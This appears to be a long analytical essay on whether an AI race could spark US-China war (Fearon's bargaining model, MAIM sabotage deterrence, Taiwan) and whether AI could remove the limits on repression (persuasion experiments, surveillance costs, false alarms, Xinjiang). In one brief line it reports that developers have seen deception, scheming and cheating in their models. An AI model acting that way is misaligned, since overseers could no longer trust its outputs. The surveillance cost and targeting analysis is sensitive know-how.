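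In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. A sincere American promise never to attack China would therefore not be enough to reassure Beijing, which might still expect to lose every later dispute over Taiwan, trade or technology. In the model, war can break out even when both governments know each other's aims and agree on each side's odds of winning.

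*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence. Its author thinks it more likely than not that a country that built superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then punish it for breaking earlier treaties. Other countries might happily accept a rival's superintelligence, the author adds, if they could be sure of sharing in the wealth and not being overpowered. Reliable lie detectors might show whether leaders meant what they signed. AI that refused to help its own country overpower others would be better still, but rivals would need to check that it had been built that way and that nobody had a copy without the restriction.

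The rising state can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that in the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make gains too, which reduced the incentive to attack them. The equivalent in AI would be to share models or chips, nearly the opposite of what American export controls do. Someone who thinks a wide American lead is essential could reasonably refuse to share them, but should count China's greater incentive to attack as a disadvantage of the lead.

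### Not knowing who is ahead

Fearon's other main explanation is that governments have private information about their strength and reasons to mislead each other about it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 90%, the two estimates add up to 140%, and no deal could satisfy both sides unless the combined damage they expected from war was worth at least 40% of what they were fighting over. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own recently reformed army. But Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and a convincing explanation would have given away the plan of attack.

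Governments seem likely to make this kind of mistake about AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that, unlike planes or missiles, AI is hard to count, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Satellites can find a data centre and show its rough size, but not which algorithms it runs. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. A government with mediocre AI could bluff, as the Soviet Union reportedly did by flying the same planes over a parade more than once. A government with excellent AI might hide it, especially if it relied on flaws in other countries' networks that those countries could fix once they knew about them.

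Spies reduce this uncertainty. The LessWrong essay suggests that a government with agents inside its rival's leading AI project would have a decent idea of what it was facing. Better security at American companies would make their models harder to steal, but it would also leave Beijing less sure of what those models could do, and Beijing may then assume the worst.

Openness reduces the danger from misjudgement, but it can increase the danger from a power shift that is really happening. Accurate information could prevent an attack if China wrongly believed that American companies were about to build superintelligence, but it could provoke one if China wrongly believed that they were years away.

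### Too little time to decide

Automated weapons and hacking tools leave people less time to consider whether an attack is real and how to respond. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials may have to make quick decisions while sorting through huge amounts of AI-generated data, some of which third parties may have faked. They accept that AI might judge more rationally than people. But they cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

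Time is especially short if whoever strikes first gains a large advantage. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. If a state has a 70% chance of winning when it attacks first and a 30% chance when its rival does, no peaceful deal will hold unless the two sides' combined costs of war are at least 40% of the stake. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when many European leaders saw a large advantage in attacking first, they had already lived in peace with the same weapons, and the advantage began to worry them only late in the crisis. It contributed to the war by leaving fewer deals that both sides could trust.

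Hacking could also push both sides to act early in a crisis. Secret access to a rival's command network or data centres is useful only until the rival finds it, so a government that has such access may want to use it before then. The rival may act early too, because it suspects that its systems have already been hacked.

Governments might also rush the decision about whether to stop a rival's AI project. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about how Washington should respond to the development of an AGI. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. If AI were improving a hundredfold a year, the rival's systems would become about three times as capable during three months of deliberation.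 That is a strong argument for acting quickly, but it would be just as persuasive to officials who had misread the evidence.

### The record of preventive attack

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way, but the political scientist Jack Levy argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. Germany's behavior in 1914 fits Levy's view. Its leaders accepted a serious risk of war because they feared the growth of the Russian army, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

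The clearest examples of preventive attacks since 1945 are those on the nuclear programmes of countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

Governments have been much more cautious with stronger opponents. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its four years of nuclear monopoly, although some Americans recommended it. In the early 1960s American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. Weeks before the first Chinese test in 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China was then much poorer than the United States and had no nuclear weapons, and such weapons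 had already destroyed two cities. American and Chinese leaders today would be considering an attack on a nuclear power over a technology whose capabilities are still unproven.

### Whether governments would attack over AI

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either superpower would attack the other's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and missile strikes on its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war for that reason.

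But they don't rule it out. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if the alternative were a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. A government could therefore be complacent for years and then become alarmed within a few weeks.

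RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but it finds an attack more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as a way to prevent one. The bargaining model suggests that this is because a country that already has AGI knows the technology works, and may expect its AI to reduce its losses in an attack and make success more likely. A country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act before knowing whether the technology works. If China reached AGI first, a Chinese attack on American AI projects might therefore be more likely than an American attack on Chinese projects would have been beforehand. The American nuclear monopoly is a counterexample, since the United States did not attack to preserve it. But an attack in the late 1940s would have meant another world war, which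 a state with superintelligent hackers might hope to avoid.

The risk of sabotage or war depends more on what leaders expect from AI than on what it can actually do. Summarizing the RAND study in his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". People who persuade governments that superintelligence will be decisive may therefore help them prepare sensibly, but also give them a reason to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) treat the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a danger in itself. They want the United States to concentrate on making its AI industry resilient and being able to counter new weapons, however AI develops.

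Karl Mueller of RAND argues in his essay for the Perry World House collection that a motive for attacking isn't enough, because leaders also have to decide that an attack would do more good than harm. Chinese leaders might decide that it wouldn't. They could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal the results, and count on using the technology better. Attacking those companies would then destroy what China hoped to copy. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

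China's dependence on American models, which the United States wants to end, could therefore help protect American data centres. The better Washington becomes at preventing China from stealing and distilling these models, the less China would lose by sabotaging the data centres. This effect may be small, but it is easy to overlook when thinking only about how to widen the lead.

Mueller lists many possible preventive attacks besides bombing. A state could target chip factories, power lines, the AI models themselves, or people, from researchers to investors. It could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs, assassins or threats. Large attacks on American soil would risk a major war, so existing US forces probably do a lot to deter them, and China's nuclear weapons give it similar protection. But if an attack fell below some unclear threshold, the victim might not know who was responsible, or might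 not think the damage worth a war.

Mueller observes that a state has little reason not to try an attack that costs almost nothing, even if it will probably fail. A thousand attempts to hack a data centre may cost less than one missile. Sabotage therefore seems considerably more likely than open war, and the worst danger may be a series of small attacks that escalates out of control.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

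In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using this threat of sabotage as a deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their argument has four steps.

1. A state that races to build superintelligence endangers every other state. If it keeps control of the AI, it may be able to dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone.
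2. Other states will find out about the project and will want to stop it to protect themselves.
3. They have ways to do so. They can secretly degrade the training of a new model, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Each state can predict this response, so none of them tries to seize a monopoly.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the world is already approaching this situation. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, and that companies build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to see more of what happens inside one another's data centres.

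In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks early because it expects to be too weak to resist later. If it could count on being able to sabotage its rival's AI project next year, it would have less reason to attack this year. But that ability might not last, because superintelligent defenders might be very good at keeping saboteurs out.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens terrible retaliation to deter others from attacking it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND assessment *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe the MAIM response as "preventive sabotage". The saboteur has to act first, against a country that has not attacked anybody, and its attack has to work.

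An attack also has to come at the right time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a plan to stop AI development by force assumes there is some level of progress that others can watch for, and that stopping a project there prevents smarter AI. A state that attacks too early hits ordinary commercial research, while one that attacks too late may find that the owner has already copied the dangerous model to other sites. If the important advance is a better algorithm, outsiders may see no change in the data centre.

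It is also unclear what should count as crossing a red line. In a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja focus on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI has broad freedom to design its successors with minimal human oversight. But companies are moving towards this gradually. OpenAI's agents already complete almost half of the research tasks in one category without help, while people still set the priorities. Beijing might draw the line at 60% or 95% of such tasks, and Washington might disagree. Mueller adds that a precise red line invites the other side to go right up to it. Leaders also dislike committing themselves in advance, and he notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to enforce their red lines in the past decade.

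Even well-timed sabotage may only cause a delay. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are sceptical of the whole strategy. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed, and an AI company can restore a damaged model from a backup. Suppose China were nine months behind and each successful attack delayed the American project by three months. China would need three successes to catch up, and if each attempt had a 50% chance, three attempts would all succeed only one time in eight. China could keep trying, but the United States would be repairing its defences and probably sabotaging Chinese projects in return. If both countries lost the same amount of time, the United States would still be ahead.

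Missiles would do more lasting damage, since AI chips are expensive and slow to replace. But the American industry is spread over many sites, and Mueller thinks crippling it with physical attacks would take far more than a few low-casualty strikes. The main difficulty for MAIM is that the attacks most likely to stop a project are also the most likely to start a war.

Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney also questioned whether powerful states would have the foresight to act. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security officials will understand the stakes. They add that an intelligence recursion would alarm even a country's allies, because it might produce AI that no state could control. This reply has become stronger since 2025, as more officials in both countries have begun to discuss such risks. However, it addresses only whether governments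 would want to sabotage a project, not whether they could.

Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, presents the original argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as partly a forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. One can accept the forecast without liking the policy. If states are going to consider sabotage anyway, it seems better for them to discuss limits beforehand and keep data centres away from cities. But announcing that sabotage is legitimate could make it more common. MAIM could fail because nobody dares to attack, or because attacks are so cheap and deniable that states don't wait for anyone to cross a red line.

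*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but objects to a world in which great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening preventive war. It proposes mutual restraint, assurances that neither side is seeking a monopoly, and societies that can withstand more shocks. Assurances face the problem Fearon described, because a state can break them once it is strong enough. Resilience is easier because a country can improve it without trusting anyone.

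### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for a dispute about AI to become a war. Its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those that American companies use for AI. China claims the island and has threatened for decades to take it by force if necessary, so a reason for war already exists. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

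China could slow American AI without attacking the United States by blockading Taiwan or damaging its chip factories. This would hurt China too, but export controls already prevent it from buying the best chips made there. The more effective the controls are, the less China has to lose from a halt in production. It would still lose a great deal, because its factories need Taiwan's less advanced chips and a blockade could bring American sanctions or warships.

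An attack on the chip supply might also come too late. It would stop new chips from leaving the factories, but the millions already in American data centres would keep running. If better software could produce superintelligence within months, as some models of an intelligence explosion suggest, a blockade would not prevent it. A blockade would matter more if progress depended on building ever-larger data centres over many years. The chip supply therefore gives China the strongest reason to attack Taiwan if AI progress is fairly slow, while a fast intelligence explosion would make the data centres more urgent targets.

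The chips also make Taiwan harder to negotiate over. Fearon explains that states can go to war over territory that strengthens whoever controls it, because the side that gives it up is weaker in every later dispute. In 1939 Stalin demanded a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid. A deal over Taiwan that gave China control of the island's chip factories could have the same problem. Even if China valued the island mainly for national reasons, Washington would have to consider what Beijing could do with the factories afterwards.

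A war over Taiwan could also spread to AI projects, even if AI played no part in starting it. Mueller points out that either side might attack the other's AI industry to force concessions or weaken its economy and armed forces. If both governments expect this, each has a reason to prepare in peacetime by hacking into power grids and data centres. The other side may discover the intrusions and mistake them for the start of a preventive attack.

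### Whether faster progress could be calming

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her essay in the Perry World House collection that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks the usual worry about speed is mistaken, because this period would be shorter if AGI came sooner and in a way that others could observe.

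Kreps also thinks AGI could make crises less dangerous once it existed. It could predict the effects of sanctions or a blockade, and how a rival might interpret a military exercise. She imagines governments and companies building separate systems that share some assumptions and formats, so that leaders in different countries would have similar forecasts of where a crisis might lead. She acknowledges that errors in these forecasts could add up if officials trusted them too much. But a shared forecast that both sides would lose a war might be useful even if the details were unreliable.

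Her argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments and rival companies can see test results, the size of training runs and other signs of progress, while the models stay secret. She accepts that one country might reveal its progress while another hid its own, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. To make cheating harder, she suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring data centres' electricity use. These methods would detect a huge training run much more reliably than they would detect a clever new algorithm.

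Kreps also expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. On that schedule, shortening the wait could prevent a decade or more of suspicion. If AGI is only a few years away, the wait is already short, and the speed of the change becomes the bigger problem.

Kreps's proposal is most useful for preventing wars that start from misjudgement. It does little about the fear of a power shift. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it knows exactly how fast it is falling behind. Faster progress could increase that fear, because the same lead in months would then produce a wider gap. Kreps's case is strongest if the two countries stay close in AI, so that the information they share is reassuring.

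Advanced AI might still help with the problem of trust. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might allow countries to make promises they couldn't break. If a rising state could bind itself this way, its rival would have much less reason to attack. But the two countries would need to have this technology, and trust it enough, before one of them pulled far ahead.

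## How AI could remove the limits on repression

A war over AI would hurt people in many countries, but the people most exposed to the Chinese government's own AI live in China. Every dictatorship so far has needed people to carry out its orders, which has limited how closely it could control everyone else. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI would remove this limit. Anthropic used the same argument in May to support chip controls that would also hold back its competitors, so the argument is worth comparing with what political scientists know about repression.

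### What has held dictators back

Watching people takes a lot of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and some 180,000 informers, roughly one for every 60 people. At the same ratio, China today would need about 23 million staff and informers. Dictators have usually saved effort by frightening the people they couldn't watch. According to Guriev and Treisman (2019), many rulers of the last century killed or imprisoned thousands of people and publicised it to deter opposition.

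The people who do the watching and punishing can also refuse. On 9 October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A single refusal achieves much less. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The party replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, when it cleared the streets around Tiananmen Square. Rulers who doubt their own soldiers can also bring in outsiders. Iran's government put down an uprising in January 2026 with live ammunition and foreign militias, killing perhaps more than 30,000 people, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026).

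Officials rarely refuse orders outright, but they constantly bend them. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a ruler depends on agents whose goals differ from his and who know more than he does about what is going on. A county official may hide a riot to protect his career, for example. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that AI might ease the problem because a government could get its information from a machine instead of from its officials.

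Fear also keeps a ruler from knowing how much support he has, because people who expect punishment for complaining pretend to be content. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania called a mass rally in December 1989, apparently expecting cheers, but the crowd jeered, and a firing squad shot him four days later. A dictator's choice of advisers makes this problem worse. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression gives a dictator more to lose if he falls, so he promotes loyal people over competent ones and makes more bad decisions.

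### From a recording to an arrest

To control people individually, a state has to collect data about them, identify who produced each piece of it, judge how loyal they are, decide what to do about the disloyal, and carry out that decision. Identifying every opponent is of little use if nobody will arrest them.

Collecting data mostly requires sensors and legal powers, and China has both. Phones, cameras, and payment and messaging apps already record much of what people do in public and online. Conversations at home are harder to monitor, but a government that can give orders to phone makers may be able to listen in without superintelligent hackers.

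Anastasopoulos and Lian think today's AI is good at confirming a person's identity when the police already have a suspect and a photograph, and at sorting leads for a human to review. They consider it much less reliable at picking out "risky" people from millions whom the police don't specifically suspect.

The second task, inferring loyalty, is the most uncertain. A language model can summarise a year of someone's messages and mark the complaints. But most people who complain never join a revolt, and some who join decide to only when they see a crowd. Predicting who will join might require far better AI than today's, and may not be possible at all.

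Current models can suggest a response to dissent, such as a warning call or a blocked promotion. They might also test different penalties on large groups, as companies test advertisements, to learn which ones silence people and which make them angrier.

Carrying out the decision is easy if the penalty is digital. Software can freeze a bank account or refuse a train ticket, and in 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Physical force still needs people. A robot that could enter a flat and restrain a struggling person without killing them would be much harder to build than an armed drone. A government that relied on machines might therefore use digital penalties for most people and lethal force for the rest, and make few arrests.

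### Amodei's four tools

Amodei lists four ways in which AI could strengthen autocracy.

- Fully autonomous weapons: swarms of millions or billions of armed drones, which could defeat foreign armies and also follow every citizen around.
- Surveillance: AI that breaks into any computer system, reads all electronic communication and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
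- Propaganda: personal AI agents that get to know people over years and shape their opinions.
- Strategic planning: a "virtual Bismarck" that advises the ruler on diplomacy, war and the economy, and on how best to use the other three tools.

He is describing AI much better than today's, and he accepts that some of these tools have legitimate defensive uses. He ranks the CCP as the most worrying potential user, followed in order by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own.

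The drones would replace enforcers who might refuse orders. But following every citizen with a drone is a long way off. If China made eight million drones a year, about the level the US Army secretary thought it could exceed, it would need 175 years to make one for each citizen. Small drones can also fly for only about half an hour at a time. Following 140,000 suspected opponents would be much easier, since one year's production would provide 57 drones for each. So a government could have enough drones to terrorise its opponents long before it could watch everyone from the air, provided it knew who they were.

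Strategic planning is the hardest of the four to assess. A ruler who surrounds himself with flatterers might benefit greatly from an AI adviser with no career to protect. But he would have to believe it when its advice was unwelcome, and its developers might have trained it to avoid subjects he disliked.

### Whether AI can change what people believe

Propaganda could reduce the need for other forms of repression, because a government doesn't have to watch or punish people who sincerely support it. Amodei thinks much more powerful models could end up "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people". Researchers have tested weaker forms of AI persuasion on tens of thousands of volunteers.

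AI is very persuasive in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Using larger models or tailoring messages to each person mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

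Newer models are more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further. Of the people who began by opposing its position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information very quickly, which is quite different from brainwashing.

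AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. However, the approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already agreed. A government would therefore need different propaganda to win over critics than to mobilise its supporters.

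The people in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the assistant Amodei worries about. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot and let them get used to it for a month. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbots quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could be worked into the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, the researchers gave another group a single open argument, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

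The hidden persuasion had little effect, mainly because basic income rarely came up in conversation. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The weekly surveys also showed no sign of an effect building up over time, which is some evidence against slow indoctrination.

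Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. But a totalitarian government could make conversations with a political tutor compulsory at school and work, which would be closer to the experiment with the large effect.

It could also keep rival arguments out. Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, told Truex that she doubts the laboratory effects would survive in a real election, where many parties compete for people's limited attention. But she said that if people came to rely on a few models to learn about the world, whoever controlled those models would have a lot of influence. State media already have some of that influence. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) cites research by Waight and colleagues, who found that language models rate governments more favourably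 when asked in the languages of countries with tighter media control.

Distrusting a chatbot may do little to protect people from being persuaded by it. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu and Hinrichs (2026) had 403 Americans debate a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. Participants initially trusted the "Chinese" chatbot less, but it persuaded them just as well.

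The experiments suggest that a government controlling both the AI and its competitors could substantially shift opinion on matters people know little about. They don't show that AI could make most people love a government that mistreats them. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, whereas someone whose brother is in prison has direct evidence against the official story. Nobody has tested what a much better model could do over several years.

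### The cost of reading everything

In the past, secret police could record far more than they could listen to. AI largely removes that limit. By a common estimate, people speak about 16,000 words a day, so China's 1.4 billion people would produce some 22 trillion words. Language models break text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the investment firm BOND cites OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 words. The country's speech would therefore come to about 30 trillion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading it all would cost $3 million a day, or $1.1 billion a year.

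Reading can now cost half as much. The programmer Simon Willison reported that DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens when it launched its small V4 Flash model in April 2026. Doubleword, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, lists an updated version at $0.09, or $0.05 if the customer can wait up to a day for the results. The police could usually wait that long, and at $0.05, reading everything would cost about $550 million a year.

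China's central and local governments together spend very roughly $200 billion a year on public security, including police and courts, so the reading would cost less than 0.3% of that. The price may also keep falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. If that continued for three more years, the annual bill would be between about $0.5 million and $4.4 million.

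But the example leaves out some larger costs. The state would need a microphone near everyone and a way to transcribe the sound. Saying 16,000 words takes nearly two hours, so the country would produce about 2.5 billion hours of speech a day. If transcribing an hour cost one cent, the total would be $9 billion a year, many times the cost of reading the transcripts.

A small model would also miss things. DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens in April, so the reading alone would cost $19 billion a year. The small model could instead choose the most suspicious 1% for the large one to read, which would add less than $200 million. A model may also need to know what a speaker said before to understand a remark. Rereading the previous ten days of speech along with each new day would raise the cost of the small model to about $6 billion. With all these additions, the total would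 still be less than a tenth of the public security budget, not counting the microphones and storage for the recordings.

Chips wouldn't be much of an obstacle either. V4 Flash uses 13 billion parameters to process each token, which takes about 26 billion calculations. Reading 30 trillion tokens a day would take around 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, running at a third of their top speed. China already has far more computing power than that. American export controls are therefore very unlikely to stop China from using AI to read its citizens' messages, even if they stop it from building the world's best AI.

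### Fourteen million false alarms

Reading everything is much easier than drawing the right conclusions from it. Suppose one in 10,000 people in China, or 140,000 people, is a real opponent of the government, and an AI system judges both opponents and everyone else correctly 99% of the time. It would catch 138,600 opponents but also flag about 14 million other people, so only about one in a hundred of the people it flagged would be an opponent.

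Anastasopoulos and Lian use the same rates to argue that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", and that no amount of processing power can change this. Their claim is too strong, because the result depends on the rate of false alarms, which better AI could reduce. If the system still caught 99% of opponents, a lower rate of false alarms would change the numbers as follows.

| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Opponents among those flagged |
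|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 million | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1.4 million | 9% |
| 0.01% | 140,000 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 14,000 | 91% |

The police could also check people a second time. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would cut the number of innocent people flagged from 14 million to 140,000. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since a man who likes bitter jokes might look disloyal both times. Using different evidence for the second check, such as whom he meets, could reduce this overlap. At one working day per case, checking everyone flagged would occupy about 56,000 officers for a year. If AI agents could do the desk work for a dollar a case, that work would cost $14 million.

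A harder problem is that nobody would know how accurate the system was. Engineers can test face recognition on photographs of people whose names they know, but they have no reliable list of secret opponents to test a loyalty score against. Overall accuracy is also misleading when opponents are so rare, since a system that labelled everyone loyal would be right 99.99% of the time.

### Would the regime mind?

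Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2006), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, explain why a dictator might knowingly punish innocent people. In their model, he falls if opponents make up more than a share *θ* of the population. If the actual share is *α*, and a fraction *q* of the people his police label as opponents really are, he has to kill or imprison this share of the population:

*m* = (*α* − *θ*) / (*q* − *θ*)

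The less reliable the labels are, the smaller *q* is and the more people he removes. Suppose 10% of people oppose him and he can survive if only 5% do. With perfect information, he removes about 5% of the population. If the police label people correctly 90% of the time, he removes 11%, and half of them are innocent. At 80% accuracy, he removes 19%, and more than two-thirds of them are innocent.

In this model, better AI would mean fewer innocent victims in any one campaign of repression. But it could also make a dictator more likely to choose repression over free elections, because it provides accurate information and makes repression easier.

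The model leaves out the anger that repression causes. If a government punished all 14 million people in the earlier example, and one relative turned against it for every ten people punished, the government would gain 1.4 million opponents, ten times as many as it had at the start. A cautious government would therefore respond to weak evidence with something mild, such as a warning or further investigation, and save prison for cases it had checked.

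False alarms might not do much to reduce fear. In the example, opponents have a 99% chance of being flagged and loyal citizens have a 1% chance, so obedience is still by far the safer choice. This would change if people came to expect punishment whatever they did, and Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that citizens learn from the system's mistakes that compliance guarantees nothing. They also think governments gain a lot from exaggerating what their AI can do, because people who believe it sees everything censor themselves. But they think this fear can turn to anger once the system has visibly failed.

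### False data, ambitious officials and opponents with AI

A surveillance system can learn only from what people reveal. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* calls this an "authoritarian data problem", because the more people censor themselves, the fewer examples of dissent there are to train AI on. An earlier abstract of his work, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI censors less accurately where there has already been more censorship and repression. Roberts told Truex that Yang also argues this can be very damaging in a crisis, when people suddenly say things that are not in the system's training data. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that governments could train on posts from freer countries. These would only partly fill the gap, because people under censorship keep inventing local puns and code words.

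This objection is stronger against older AI, which needed many labelled examples of banned posts. A modern language model is trained on a great deal of political writing, and its user can describe in a few sentences what to look for. The government could also create the missing data by using AI to pose as dissidents and seeing who responds. Police have long used this trick, but it used to require a trained agent for each target. Once people knew about it, they would trust nobody, and the data would become unreliable again. But real opponents would also find it very hard to find each other, which might be enough for the government.

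Officials distort information too. In July 1937 Stalin's secret police set regional limits totalling 75,950 executions and invited regional chiefs to ask for more. The chief in Western Siberia had already said he could execute 10,924 people, and received a limit of 5,000. By the end of the operation, Gregory and colleagues report, the police had sentenced 386,798 people to death, about five times the original total. Officials whose bosses reward vigilance could similarly inflate the number of people an AI system flags by lowering the score that counts as dangerous. They could also raise that score to hide trouble if their bosses wanted calm.

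AI could let Beijing bypass local officials by sending camera footage and messages straight to the capital. People would still have to set the thresholds, maintain the system and decide whether to trust its results. The ruler would therefore depend on a few thousand engineers and security officials instead of millions of police and informers. A small group is easier to watch and reward, but each member could do more damage. The AI might also be unreliable. Amodei lists deception, scheming and cheating among the behaviours developers have seen in their models.

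Opponents could have AI as well. Roberts expects activists to use the same technology to get round each new control, as they have with internet censorship. An open-weight model on a laptop could help someone disguise their writing style or spot a police impostor. Amodei replies that defences work only if the AI behind them is about as powerful as the attacker's, and that ordinary people won't have AI that powerful.

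He is probably right about the balance of computing power, since a government can fill data centres with chips and check who else is buying them. Opponents can do some things with less computing power, because hiding one message takes much less than searching a billion. But the government can store what it doesn't understand today and search it again with later models, so a dissident's disguise has to work against future AI too.

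## What China's use of AI for surveillance and censorship shows so far

Chinese police and censors have used AI for more than a decade, so some predictions about AI and repression can be checked against experience. The evidence varies a lot in quality. Leaked police files and purchase records show what officials did and bought. Company brochures and local government announcements are less reliable because they are often meant to impress customers or superiors.

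### Xinjiang

From late 2016 the Chinese government detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, a far-western region where about 13 million of them live. According to credible estimates, "political education" camps held up to a million people. To help decide whom to investigate, police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines records about residents and flags those who seem suspicious.

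The most detailed account of how the platform worked is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). For the report, Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered a November 2017 version of the phone app that officials used to communicate with the platform. The investigators had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they could see what officials had to record and whom they had to investigate, but not how the central system worked.

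The platform took in data from cameras, checkpoints, visitor registers at housing estates, and "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Officials collected much of the rest on home visits, including the colour of a family's car and each person's height to the centimetre. They linked all of it to people's national identity numbers.

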